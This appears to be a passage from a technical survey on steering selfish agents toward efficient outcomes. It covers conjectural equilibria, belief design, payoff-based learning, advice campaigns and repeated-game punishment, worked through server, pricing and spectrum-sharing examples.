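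The constant guarantees also depend on what the platform values and what the agents can do. Fractionally subadditive values are a wider class than those with diminishing returns. For this wider class, no payment rule that the platform can compute from a manageable number of evaluations of $v$ guarantees much more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ at coarse correlated equilibria. If a creator chooses which of $m$ possible videos to make, instead of just whether to take part, the best guarantee falls in proportion to $1/\log m$, even with one creator and additive values. A rule that pays well for a few videos may pay too little for many, and the platform cannot see how many the creator's costs would make worthwhile.

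## Acting on beliefs about how others respond

Su and van der Schaar propose changing what each user of a shared server expects to happen when that user changes its own rate. Unlike the remedies so far, which rely on messages, payments or a designer who rewrites payoffs, this approach leaves payoffs unchanged and needs no messages during play.

### Conjectural equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others won't change their choices if it changes its own. A server user who instead believed the others would send more traffic whenever it did would expect to gain less from adding traffic, and so would send less. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, trace the study of such beliefs to Bowley's 1924 work on competing firms.

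Let $s_n(a)$ be the state that player $n$ faces, which sums up everything about the joint action that matters to it besides its own action. In the server game, the state is the spare capacity. Player $n$ need not know the others' actions or payoffs. It has a belief $\tilde s_n$, which assigns an expected state to each action it could take. A joint action $a^*$ and a set of beliefs form a conjectural equilibrium if, for every player,

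$$\tilde s_n(a_n^*) = s_n(a^*) \quad\text{and}\quad a_n^* \text{ maximises } u_n\big(a_n, \tilde s_n(a_n)\big).$$

Each player observes the state it expected and believes that no other action would do better. It therefore tests its belief only at the action it takes. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player expects no reaction from the others.

### Linear beliefs

Su and van der Schaar give each user a belief in the form of a straight line,

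$$\tilde s_n(a_n) = \lambda_n\,(\bar a_n - a_n) + \bar s_n ,$$

where $\bar s_n$ and $\bar a_n$ are the state and the user's own action in the previous round. The slope $\lambda_n > 0$ is how much spare capacity the user expects to lose for each unit it adds. (It isn't a shadow price here.) A unit of user $n$'s action directly takes up $\tau_n$ of the capacity $\mu$, so $\lambda_n = \tau_n$ is the Nash belief. With a larger $\lambda_n$, the user expects the others to add traffic when it does.

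Each round, the user maximises $a_n^{\beta_n}\,\tilde s_n(a_n)$, where $\beta_n$ measures how much it cares about its rate. This gives the update

$$a_n \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\beta_n}{1+\beta_n}\left(\bar a_n + \frac{\bar s_n}{\lambda_n}\right).$$

Take two users with $\mu = \tau = \beta = 1$ and let both have $\lambda = 2$, so that each expects the other to match any increase. User 1's update becomes $a_1 \leftarrow (1 - a_2 + a_1)/4$, and user 2's is the mirror image. From (0.5, 0.1), play goes as follows:

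| Round | User 1's rate | User 2's rate | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The total load is optimal after one round, and the difference between the users then halves every round. They end at the cooperative optimum, where each gets 0.125 instead of the 0.111 at the Nash equilibrium.

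For general slopes, play can rest only where $\lambda_n a_n = \beta_n s$ for every user, with $s$ the spare capacity. Solving these equations gives

$$a_n = \frac{\beta_n\,\mu}{\lambda_n\Big(1+\sum_m \tau_m\beta_m/\lambda_m\Big)} .$$

This is the formula for a Pareto-optimal point with weights $\omega_n = \tau_n/\lambda_n$. Those weights must add up to 1, so the resting point is Pareto optimal exactly when

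$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\tau_n}{\lambda_n} = 1 .$$

With Nash beliefs the sum is $N$. Some slopes that satisfy the condition favour some users over others, so whoever sets the slopes also decides how to divide the gains. In the two-user game, slopes of 1.5 and 3 also satisfy it, but user 1 then gets 0.167 and user 2 gets 0.083.

Conjectural equilibrium predicts almost nothing unless beliefs are restricted, so it matters where the beliefs come from. Su and van der Schaar prove that every joint action that gives all users a positive payoff is a conjectural equilibrium for some slopes, namely $\lambda_n = \beta_n s/a_n$. If the two users send 0.6 and 0.3, slopes of 1/6 and 1/3 support that outcome, even though its efficiency is only 0.36. Each user would have to believe that sending more makes the other send less. Park and van der Schaar also show that any set of transmission probabilities on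 a shared channel can be a conjectural equilibrium.

### When play settles

Su and van der Schaar prove that simultaneous best responses to these beliefs converge exactly when

$$\sum_{n}\frac{\beta_n}{1+2\beta_n}\cdot\frac{\tau_n}{\lambda_n} < 1 .$$

For identical users with $\beta = 1$ and Nash beliefs, the left-hand side is $N/3$, so the rates converge with two users but not with three. Two users who start from equal rates halve their distance from the equilibrium every round. Three users who each start at 0.2 alternate between 0.3 and 0.2 forever. With ten users, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 4.5 each round.

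Pareto-optimal beliefs always pass this test. The fraction $\beta_n/(1+2\beta_n)$ is below 1/2 and the ratios $\tau_n/\lambda_n$ add up to 1, so the sum is below 1/2 for any number of users. A user with a steeper belief reacts less to any change in spare capacity, which prevents overshooting.

In Su and van der Schaar's three-user example with $\beta = (1.5, 1, 0.5)$, users whose beliefs have slopes of three times $\tau_n$ reach the Pareto-optimal point in about eight rounds, because the error eventually shrinks by about 44 per cent per round. With Nash beliefs they would also converge, but the error would shrink by only 6 per cent per round. Convergence is slow under any beliefs if two or more users have a high $\beta$. If two users have $\beta = 9$, for example, some of the difference between them shrinks by only 10 per cent per round.

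Users whose slopes fail the test can still settle if they move only part of the way to their best response, as in the Jacobi update. For any positive slopes, a small enough step guarantees convergence. The three users who alternated between 0.2 and 0.3 would reach their equilibrium of 0.25 in one round if each moved halfway.

Convergence is less assured in the shared channel. Su and van der Schaar report that outcomes arbitrarily close to its Pareto boundary are stable, but best responses may converge to them only from nearby starting points.

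### Setting the slopes in advance

During play, a user needs to know only its own rate and the spare capacity, which it can infer from its delay, whereas price exchange requires new messages in every round. Su and van der Schaar acknowledge that their approach still requires coordination, but at an earlier stage, when a protocol sets the slopes.

A protocol that can set slopes could presumably set rates too, but slopes require less information because the Pareto condition involves neither the capacity nor the $\beta_n$. If the capacity doubles, two users with $\lambda = 2$ each move to a rate of 0.5, which is the new optimum.

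Setting the protocol's slopes requires knowing how many users there will be. Suppose every slope is set to 10 for ten identical users, but only two turn up. They use a sixth of the capacity, and efficiency is 0.56, well below the 0.89 of the Nash equilibrium. If the slopes are instead set to 2 for two users and ten turn up, efficiency is also 0.56. This is better than the Nash equilibrium's 0.33, but simultaneous best responses no longer converge, so users have to take smaller steps.

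In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) use a coordinator who picks a target outcome, works out beliefs that would lead each player to choose its part of the target, and gives the players those beliefs. Each player then solves a problem that doesn't involve the others' choices. In one example, the two-user server game with logarithmic payoffs, they derive the belief that the other user will match one's own rate, which is the same as $\lambda = 2$.

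Their coordinator has to know the slopes of the players' payoffs, and they concede that players may not trust beliefs that a central body gives them. In their alternative, the coordinator gives each player only a target payoff, and the player works out a belief and an action that fit it. This can fail badly because different actions can fit the same target. In the server game, a user with a target of 0.125 could send 0.5, believing that the other user sends 0.25 and would respond to any increase by cutting back half as much. If both users did this, they would fill the server and get nothing.

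### What a deviation would reveal

At (0.25, 0.25), both users see the spare capacity of 0.5 that they expected. If user 1 then raises its rate to 0.35, it expects spare capacity to fall to 0.3, because its belief has a slope of 2. But user 2 has not had time to react, so spare capacity falls only to 0.4, and user 1's payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.14.

The belief looks even less accurate once user 2 reacts. If user 1 stays at 0.35, user 2 sees less spare capacity and gradually cuts its rate to 0.217. User 1 expected user 2 to match each unit it added, but user 2 instead removes a third of a unit for each. User 1's payoff rises further, to 0.152. User 1 can therefore learn from a single experiment that its belief is wrong and that deviating is profitable.

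Morri and colleagues distinguish several degrees of consistency that bear on this objection. The weakest requires only that a player's payoff at the target is what it expected. A stronger one requires the player to be right about the others' actions there. The beliefs in their server example meet both requirements. A further requirement is that the slope of the belief matches that of the others' real best responses. The example fails this one because the belief has a slope of 1, while the other user's best response has a slope of −1/2.

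Economists have raised related objections for decades. As Müller and Normann noted in 2005, critics complained that models with such beliefs do not explain where the beliefs come from, and attempts to derive them from rationality alone had failed. One reply treats a belief as shorthand for a repeated game, in which the others can respond later.

The objection is much weaker when the user is a device and $\lambda_n$ is a setting in its software. No one then has to believe anything, but the owner must be unable to change the setting or have no reason to.

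A manager can also make the beliefs true. In Park and van der Schaar's channel game, a manager intervenes according to a rule that is linear in each user's transmission probability, so users with suitable linear beliefs correctly predict the effect of a deviation. At the server, a manager could add one unit of dummy traffic for every unit by which a user exceeds 0.25. User 1 would then lose two units of spare capacity for each extra unit it sent, and (0.25, 0.25) would be a Nash equilibrium. The manager would send no dummy traffic if neither user exceeded 0.25. Park and van der Schaar warn that performance may suffer while users learn how the manager responds.

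### The user who keeps the Nash belief

Owners have a reason to change the setting. Suppose user 2 keeps $\lambda = 2$ while user 1 uses the Nash belief, $\lambda = 1$. The formula for the resting point gives rates of 0.4 and 0.2, with a spare capacity of 0.4. User 1 gets 0.16, 28 per cent more than at the optimum, and user 2 gets 0.08, less than at the Nash equilibrium.

| Slopes of users 1 and 2 | Rates | Payoffs | Efficiency |
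|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.160, 0.080 | 0.96 |
| 2/3 and 2 | 0.50, 0.17 | 0.167, 0.056 | 0.89 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.89 |

If the users can choose only between slopes of 1 and 2, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

The incentive to deviate grows with the number of users. If nine of ten users have the efficient slope of 10 and one has the Nash belief, that user's payoff rises from 0.025 to 0.119, while each other user's payoff falls from 0.025 to 0.012. Efficiency is still 0.90.

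### Beliefs that match real reactions

User 1 can do better than the Nash belief against a user with $\lambda = 2$. After user 2 reacts, spare capacity ends up 2/3 of a unit lower for each unit user 1 adds. If user 1's belief has this slope of 2/3, user 1 sends 0.5 and gets 0.167, as in the table. Economists call a belief consistent if its slope matches the others' real reaction.

Possajennikov (2015), in *Conjectural Variations in Aggregative Games*, asks which beliefs would survive if players with higher payoffs became more common. He studies symmetric games in which a payoff depends on the player's own action and on an aggregate, such as total traffic. Under some regularity conditions, only consistent beliefs can survive if players meet in groups drawn at random from a very large population. The result also holds if players choose their beliefs deliberately, in which case only consistent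 beliefs can be a Nash equilibrium of that choice.

If the other server user has a slope of $\lambda$, their real reaction implies a slope of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is always smaller. If the users took turns fitting their beliefs to each other's reactions, the slope would fall from 2 to 2/3, then 2/5, 2/7 and on towards zero. The load would approach capacity and both payoffs would approach zero.

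In Possajennikov's own example, firms in a market choose quantities, and their increasing unit costs prevent such a collapse. If each server user also had a cost of $a_n^2/2$, the consistent slope would be 0.62. Efficiency would be 0.85 with consistent beliefs and 0.94 at the Nash equilibrium.

Selection is even harsher in a small population where everyone competes in the same game, because a player can get ahead by hurting its rivals more than itself. Possajennikov proves that the only belief that can survive in such a population is that one's own action does not change the aggregate. In the server game with costs, efficiency would then fall to 0.56.

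Consistent beliefs do harm here because a server user who sees more traffic sends less, which rewards others for sending more. Sellers often react the other way. If one raises its price, its rival's best response is to raise its own, so a consistent belief discourages undercutting. Morri and colleagues discuss a two-player game with reactions of this kind, due to Olsder, in which both players do better with consistent beliefs than at the Nash equilibrium. Consistent beliefs can be hard to write down, however. According to *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025), two competing firms with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent polynomial beliefs.

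### Beliefs learned from data

Light and Wang show how sellers can act on such beliefs without thinking about their rivals' reactions. Each seller varies its price slightly around a current level, fits a straight line to the resulting sales, and moves part of the way towards the price that would maximise its revenue according to that line. The seller may see only some of its rivals' prices, or none.

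Suppose two sellers each sell $1 - p_i + 0.5\,p_j$ units at prices $p_i$ and $p_j$, and neither sees the other's price. If they vary their prices independently, each correctly estimates that it loses one unit of sales for each unit it adds to its price, and prices settle at the Nash equilibrium of 0.67. If the two prices always move up and down together, each seller's data also include the effect of its rival's price. Each then estimates a loss of only 0.5 units and raises its price, until both reach 1, which maximises their joint revenue. If the correlation between their price changes is 0.5, prices settle at 0.80.

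The sellers behave as though each expected its rival to follow its price changes. They never agree to this, and they don't need to synchronise their experiments on purpose. Light and Wang point out that shared repricing software and limits on how often sellers may update prices can push many experiments into the same time slots. The cooperative optimum in this example counts only the sellers' revenue, and customers pay 50 per cent more there than at the Nash equilibrium.

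Correlation can also push prices below the Nash level. For example, two small sellers might both see a large seller's prices but not each other's. If each small seller's price experiments have a correlation of 0.8 with the large seller's and 0.5 with the other small seller's, and all three vary their prices by the same amount, the small sellers' prices tend to move in opposite directions once the large seller's price is taken into account. Each acts as though raising its own price by one unit would make the other cut its price by 0.39. If sellers see all their rivals' prices, the bias disappears and the procedure leads to the Nash equilibrium. Light and Wang prove that, under suitable conditions on demand, the mean squared error in prices falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ periods, whichever equilibrium the sellers are approaching.

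The same calculation suggests how server users could learn efficient slopes. Suppose each of $N$ identical users with $\tau = 1$ varies its rate slightly and estimates how spare capacity changes with it. If the users vary their rates independently, each learns a slope of 1, the Nash belief. If a protocol makes them all vary their rates in step, each learns a slope of $N$, which satisfies the Pareto condition. Their data would then support the efficient belief, but a user who experimented out of step would discover the Nash belief and could profit from it.

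In other work, players choose among possible beliefs by how well each predicts what they observe. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024) proves that beliefs updated in this way eventually fit the observations as well as any belief the player considers. If play also converges, it reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally on its best-fitting belief, though that belief may still be wrong about actions that nobody tries.

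The outcome of learning can depend heavily on an agent's initial beliefs. In *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, Wellman and Hu put an agent that models the others' responses into a market with simpler traders. Play reliably reached a conjectural equilibrium, but the agent's own actions tended to make its expectations come true. Depending on its initial belief, the agent could end up better or worse off than if it had not modeled the others.

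## Learning from payoffs and repeated play

Sellers who fit a line to their own sales still act on a belief about how the market responds. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) propose a rule that needs no such belief. Each player knows only its own past actions and payoffs. If everyone follows the rule, the players spend almost all their time at the cooperative optimum, even when it is not a Nash equilibrium.

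### Trial and error

Their motivating case is a wind farm, where the aim is to maximise total output, but a turbine that extracts more power from the wind leaves less for the turbines behind it. Marginal-contribution payoffs would help, but engineers don't understand the airflow well enough to calculate them. Each turbine can still measure its own output.

Every player keeps a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The rule uses a small experimentation rate $\varepsilon$ and a constant $c$ larger than the number of players $N$. Each round goes as follows:

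1. A content player repeats its benchmark action with probability $1-\varepsilon^c$ and otherwise tries one of its other actions at random. A discontent player picks any of its actions with equal probability.
2. Each player observes its payoff $u_n$.
3. A content player whose action and payoff both match its benchmarks changes nothing.
4. Any other player becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u_n}$ and adopts its latest action and payoff as benchmarks. Otherwise it becomes discontent.

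With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a player accepts a payoff of 2/3 one time in ten and a payoff of 1/3 one time in a hundred.

Marden and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma with $c = 2$. Two players get 1/2 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 2/3 and leaves the other with 0. The long-run shares of time work out at roughly:

| Outcome | Total payoff | Share of time, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Share of time, $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ |
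|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 75% | 97% |
| One defects (either player) | 2/3 | 15% | 2% |
| Both defect | 2/3 | 9% | 1% |

The players must be committed to following the rule. A content cooperator that tries defecting raises its payoff from 1/2 to 2/3, but with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it still becomes discontent with probability 0.9. A selfish player would keep defecting. The rule therefore suits turbines with one owner better than it suits rival firms.

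### Why the highest total wins

Suppose all the players are discontent and happen to choose the joint action $a$. They all accept it with probability

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\varepsilon^{1-u_n(a)} = \varepsilon^{N-W(a)},$$

where $W(a)$ is the total payoff. Once they are content, somebody has to experiment before anything changes, and the probability of that is of the order of $\varepsilon^c$ whatever the joint action is. Time spent at $a$ is therefore roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{-W(a)}$. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation has a total that is higher by 1/3, which makes it about $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$ times as common as mutual defection. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the joint actions with the highest total take up all the time.

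The constant $c$ must exceed $N$ so that players are less likely to leave a content state than to reach one. Marden and colleagues compare the powers of $\varepsilon$ along every route between states to show that direct moves from one content state to another don't invalidate the argument.

The exponents add up the players' payoffs, so the payoffs need a common scale. If each player divided its payoffs by its own maximum, the procedure would maximise the sum of those fractions instead of the original sum.

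The result also requires interdependence, meaning that however the players are split into two groups, and whatever they are currently doing, each group can change the payoff of someone in the other. Discontent then spreads until everyone is searching. In one counterexample without interdependence, player 1 gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The best total is 1, with both at B. But player 2's discontent never spreads to player 1, who spends nearly all its time at A, so player 2 settles on A as well, for a total of 3/4.

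In the server game, any change in one user's rate changes the other users' delay. Interdependence therefore holds as long as no user can choose a rate of zero, because a user that sends nothing gets a payoff of zero whatever the others do.

*Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that learning of this kind selects the joint actions with the highest welfare even when independent random disturbances affect the game in each round.

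### The price in time

A small $\varepsilon$ keeps players at the optimum for a long time, but it also keeps them at any other outcome where they settle. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, two players who start out content with mutual defection play about 500,000 rounds before either one experiments. They then search for about 1,000 rounds before settling again. With $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, the wait for an experiment is about 500 billion rounds.

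More players make this worse because $c$ must exceed $N$. With ten players and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, someone experiments less than once in a billion rounds on average. The search also takes longer. If each of the ten players has ten actions, discontent players choose a given joint action with a probability of one in ten billion per round. The theorem describes long-run behavior, which large groups may never reach.

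Each player's private budget determines its list of actions. The theorem needs each list to be finite, so the designer divides the budget into units and lists every way the player can allocate them. A transmitter with ten units of power has 11 ways to allocate them all across two bands, 66 across three and 3,003 across six. With six bands, two such transmitters have about nine million joint actions to search. Larger units shorten the list but may leave out the optimum. In the two-band example where the optimum is for users to take separate bands, even the coarsest list includes the optimum, since each user puts all its power in one band.

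Shared budgets fit less well, because a player's list of actions cannot depend on what the others are doing. A designer could give everyone a payoff of zero whenever the total exceeds the budget, but the players would still exceed it while searching. If two discontent players share a budget of 10 units and each picks a whole number from 0 to 10 at random, they exceed the budget 45 per cent of the time.

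In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (2010), Pradelski and Young had already devised a related rule with a more modest target, the best pure Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, it selects mutual defection. When travellers can share either a cheap link or an expensive one, it selects the cheap one, so the players' inefficiency is given by the price of stability instead of the price of anarchy. In games without a pure equilibrium, according to Young, the time spent in each state depends on the total payoff and on the largest gain any player could make by deviating.

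More recent work gives players a little more information. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) uses one-bit feedback to seek the optimum, and *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) studies learning over changing networks.

### Play that never settles

Selfish learners who fail to reach equilibrium can also earn more than they would at equilibrium. In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues study three players in a circle who each choose heads or tails. Each player gets 0 if its choice matches that of the player before it, 1 if it plays heads against that player's tails, and $M$ if it plays tails against that player's heads.

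At the only Nash equilibrium, everyone plays heads with probability $1/(M+1)$. Each player's expected payoff is $M/(M+1)$, which is less than 1. The total is $M+1$ whenever the three choices are not all the same, so this is the optimum. The equilibrium does badly because all three players choose tails too often. For $M = 7$, that happens 67 per cent of the time, and efficiency is

$$\frac{3M}{(M+1)^2} = \frac{21}{64} \approx 0.33 .$$

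Now let the players make best responses one at a time. For $M = 7$, play runs through six combinations and then starts again:

| Choices of players 1, 2 and 3 | Payoffs | Next to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails, tails | 1, 7, 0 | Player 3 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0, 7, 1 | Player 1 |
| Tails, tails, heads | 7, 0, 1 | Player 2 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 7, 1, 0 | Player 3 |
| Tails, heads, tails | 0, 1, 7 | Player 1 |
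| Heads, heads, tails | 1, 0, 7 | Player 2 |

The total payoff is 8 at every step. At least one player always has a payoff of zero and a reason to move, so play never stops. Each player averages 2.67, compared with 0.875 at the equilibrium.

Best responses are an abrupt way to learn. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also analyse the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average. If $x_n$ is the probability that player $n$ chooses heads, player 1's probability changes at the rate

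$$\dot x_1 = x_1(1-x_1)\big(1-(M+1)x_3\big).$$

The paper proves that for $M \ge 7$ total payoff tends to the optimum, unless all three players start with exactly the same probability. Total payoff rises whenever it is at or below its equilibrium level. Once it is above that level, the product $\prod_n x_n^M(1-x_n)$ shrinks towards zero, which pushes at least one player towards a definite choice. Play then approaches the same six-step cycle.

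The total payoff is good, but players wait a long time between payoffs. A player with a payoff of zero must raise the probability of its better action, which starts lower on each pass, so each wait is longer than the last. A player who cares about the next hundred rounds may earn much less than the average in them.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) reviews theory and experiments showing that cycles are common in learning. But cycles that improve welfare are a special case. The replicator dynamic has vanishing regret, so smoothness bounds apply to it. However, Ligett and Piliouras (2011) point out that in the worst case, regret-minimising algorithms do no better than the worst Nash equilibrium.

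An example in Leshem and Zehavi has the opposite result. Two users send to a receiver that can decode both signals. Each user chooses what fraction of the time to send at a high rate, and sends at a low rate the rest of the time. If the fractions add up to more than 1, nothing gets through. When the signals are three times as strong as the noise, the high rate is 1 and the low rate is 0.40. Every pair of fractions that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium with the optimal total rate of 1.40. If both users make best responses simultaneously, they both choose the high rate and get nothing, then both switch to the low rate, and keep alternating between the two. Their total rate averages 0.40, an efficiency of 0.29. If they take turns responding, they reach an equilibrium.

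### Advice that some players follow

When a game has good and bad equilibria, a little public information can move players from a bad one to a good one. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, model an advertising campaign in which a planner recommends an action to every player, and each follows the advice with probability $\alpha$. The followers keep playing their recommended actions while the rest reach an equilibrium among themselves. The campaign then ends, and all players make best responses until no one can gain by switching.

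Suppose 100 commuters can each drive at a cost of 1 or share a bus that costs 10 in total. If all of them drive, nobody wants to be the only passenger, and efficiency is 0.1. If 20 people follow a campaign's advice to take the bus, the next passenger would pay 10/21, or about 0.48, so the other 80 join. Each then pays 0.1 and has no reason to leave when the campaign ends. If only five follow the advice, the next passenger would pay 1.67, so nobody joins and the five go back to their cars.

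Balcan and colleagues prove that, in cost-sharing games with $N$ players on any network, the expected cost after the campaign is at most on the order of $(\log N)/\alpha$ times the optimum. Efficiency is therefore at least on the order of $\alpha/\log N$, compared with $1/N$ at the worst equilibrium.

Without advice, commuters who learn only from their own costs can take far too long to fill a shared bus. Balcan and colleagues give each commuter many cars to choose from and let the commuters respond one at a time, with occasional mistakes. As long as commuters never favor an option that has always been worse, a bus that costs $k$ gains $k$ passengers only after at least $k!$ moves on average, which is about 3.6 million for $k = 10$.

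In other games, a campaign is only guaranteed to help if a majority of players follow its advice. In a consensus game, each player picks one of two colours and incurs a cost of 1 for every neighbour who picked the other. If everyone has many neighbours, a campaign brings cost within a constant factor of the optimum when $\alpha$ is above one half. Below one half, it guarantees nothing better than the worst equilibrium, because the neighbours who ignore the advice can outnumber those who follow it.

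In some games, two players can make the advice fail by ignoring it. Suppose each player has one job and wants to minimize the total load on the machine running it. Each job adds almost no load to its own machine and a load of 1 to any other. If jobs 1 and 2 are on each other's machines, neither player gains by moving alone, even if everyone else follows the advice, because the job would have to share its own machine with the other job.

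Selfish players may not obediently follow a campaign's advice, so Balcan and colleagues also study a model in which every player switches at random between following the advice and playing its best response, and later commits to whichever it prefers. In cost-sharing games, the resulting costs are still within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. Someone must still work out good advice, which can be computationally hard.

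### Repeated play with punishment

Selfish players can keep an agreement without a planner if they meet again. Suppose a player gets $u^C$ per round under the agreement, $u^D$ in a round when it deviates alone, and $u^E$ per round at the Nash equilibrium. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. It can represent patience or the probability that the players meet again.

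Under a trigger strategy, everyone keeps to the agreement until somebody deviates and then plays the Nash equilibrium for ever. Scaled to an average per round, keeping to the agreement is worth $u^C$ and deviating is worth $(1-\delta)u^D + \delta u^E$. Deviation does not pay if

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{u^D-u^C}{u^D-u^E} .$$

In the two-band example with a power budget of 100, the threshold is only 0.044, because deviating gains a user little and the punishment costs it more than half its rate. Elsewhere players need more patience:

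| Game | Agreement | Deviation | Equilibrium | Lowest sufficient $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bands, $P = 100$ | 6.66 | 6.82 | 3.10 | 0.044 |
| Public good, 4 players, $m = 0.5$ | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Server, 2 users | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.53 |
| Server, 10 users | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.75 |
| Server, 100 users | 0.0025 | 0.0638 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |

The server figures assume identical users with $\beta = 1$ and a capacity of 1. A user who deviates alone at a crowded server multiplies its payoff, so only a patient user resists deviating.

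On the collision channel, repeated play lets users take turns without any punishment. If user 1 transmits in odd slots and user 2 in even ones, a user that transmits out of turn causes a collision and gains nothing. The actions in each slot are already an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so the schedule holds however impatient the users are, as long as they agree whose turn it is.

Repetition adds good equilibria but does not remove bad ones. In the two-band example, the price of stability rises from 0.46 to 1, but the price of anarchy stays at 0.46 because spreading power evenly in every round is still an equilibrium. Users therefore need a convention for choosing among the equilibria. Cooperation also requires that they not know which round is the last, because nobody can punish a deviation after it. If they did know, they would play the one-round game's only equilibrium in the last round,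 then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

### Which agreements a threat can support

Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, apply trigger strategies to radio systems that share a band with the same noise and channel gains at all frequencies. Sufficiently patient systems can sustain an agreement that gives each of them a higher rate than it would get if all of them spread their power evenly across the band. The threat to punish a violation by spreading power evenly is credible because even spreading is itself an equilibrium, so no system gains by refusing to carry it out.

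They also prove that no equilibrium of the repeated game can give a system less than its rate under full spreading. A system can always get at least that rate by spreading its power evenly, whatever the others do, because evenly spread interference is the most harmful kind.

Strong users can therefore be hard to discipline. Suppose user 1 has a power of 10 and user 2 a power of 1, with noise of 1. The product of their rates is largest when user 1 gets about 61 per cent of the band, which gives rates of about 2.51 and 0.72. If user 2's signal reaches user 1's receiver with a gain of 10 and the reverse gain is 0.5, full spreading would cut user 1's rate to 0.93, so user 2 can deter user 1 by threatening to spread. If both cross gains are 1.1, user 1 would get 2.53 under full spreading, slightly more than the 2.51 it gets from the agreement, so it needs a slightly larger share of the band to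 stay in.

The loss here is tiny, but Etkin and colleagues find larger ones for two users with equal power. When signals are ten times as strong as the noise, the worse-affected user can lose up to half the rate it would get under the ideal agreement, though only if the cross gains are very unequal. The loss is at most about 5 per cent when signals are a tenth as strong as the noise, because interference then matters little.

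### Detecting deviations

The threshold assumes that players see every deviation before the next round. If they need $d$ rounds to notice, the deviator collects $u^D$ in each of those rounds, and the condition applies to $\delta^d$ instead of $\delta$. With $d = 10$, the lowest sufficient $\delta$ rises from 0.044 to 0.73 in the two-band example and from 0.75 to 0.97 for ten server users.

False alarms do more damage. In the two-band example with $\delta = 0.99$, suppose that a round in which both users comply triggers punishment with probability 0.01. Permanent punishment then reduces the average discounted rate from 6.66 to 4.89. At $\delta = 0.999$ the rate falls to 3.42, because more patient users give more weight to the rounds after the agreement has collapsed.

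Shorter punishments avoid most of this loss. If users spread their power for one round after an alarm and then return to separate bands, the average at $\delta = 0.99$ is 6.62. One round is enough to deter cheating even if the alarm detects only one deviation in ten. The deviator gains 0.17 at once, but the extra risk of punishment lowers its expected later payoff by about 0.31. This works because the punishment is severe compared with the gain, which is not true at a crowded server.

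Teng, Guo and Honig (2014), in *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum*, study mobile operators that use the same unlicensed bands. Their approach also relies on credible punishment or a mechanism for reporting violations, and they suggest building either into the devices. If every operator complies and no false alarms occur, nobody has to carry out the punishment.

Before they can agree on anything, systems have to know one another's channel gains, and each may gain by misreporting its own. Etkin and colleagues add a measurement stage with several checks, and any detected lie triggers full spreading:

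- A transmitter sends a test message at the highest rate that the reported gain would allow. A receiver that overstated the gain cannot decode it.
- Several transmitters send at once with randomly chosen powers, and the receiver has to report the total interference. It can pass with false gains only by scaling them all by the same factor.
- The systems check whether the reported gains fit any possible arrangement of transmitters and receivers in space, which can reveal such scaling.
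- A system decodes part of another's traffic to check that its data rate matches the agreement.

The last check works only if some other receiver picks up the suspect's signal more clearly than the suspect's own receiver does. Such a receiver is easier to find in a dense network.
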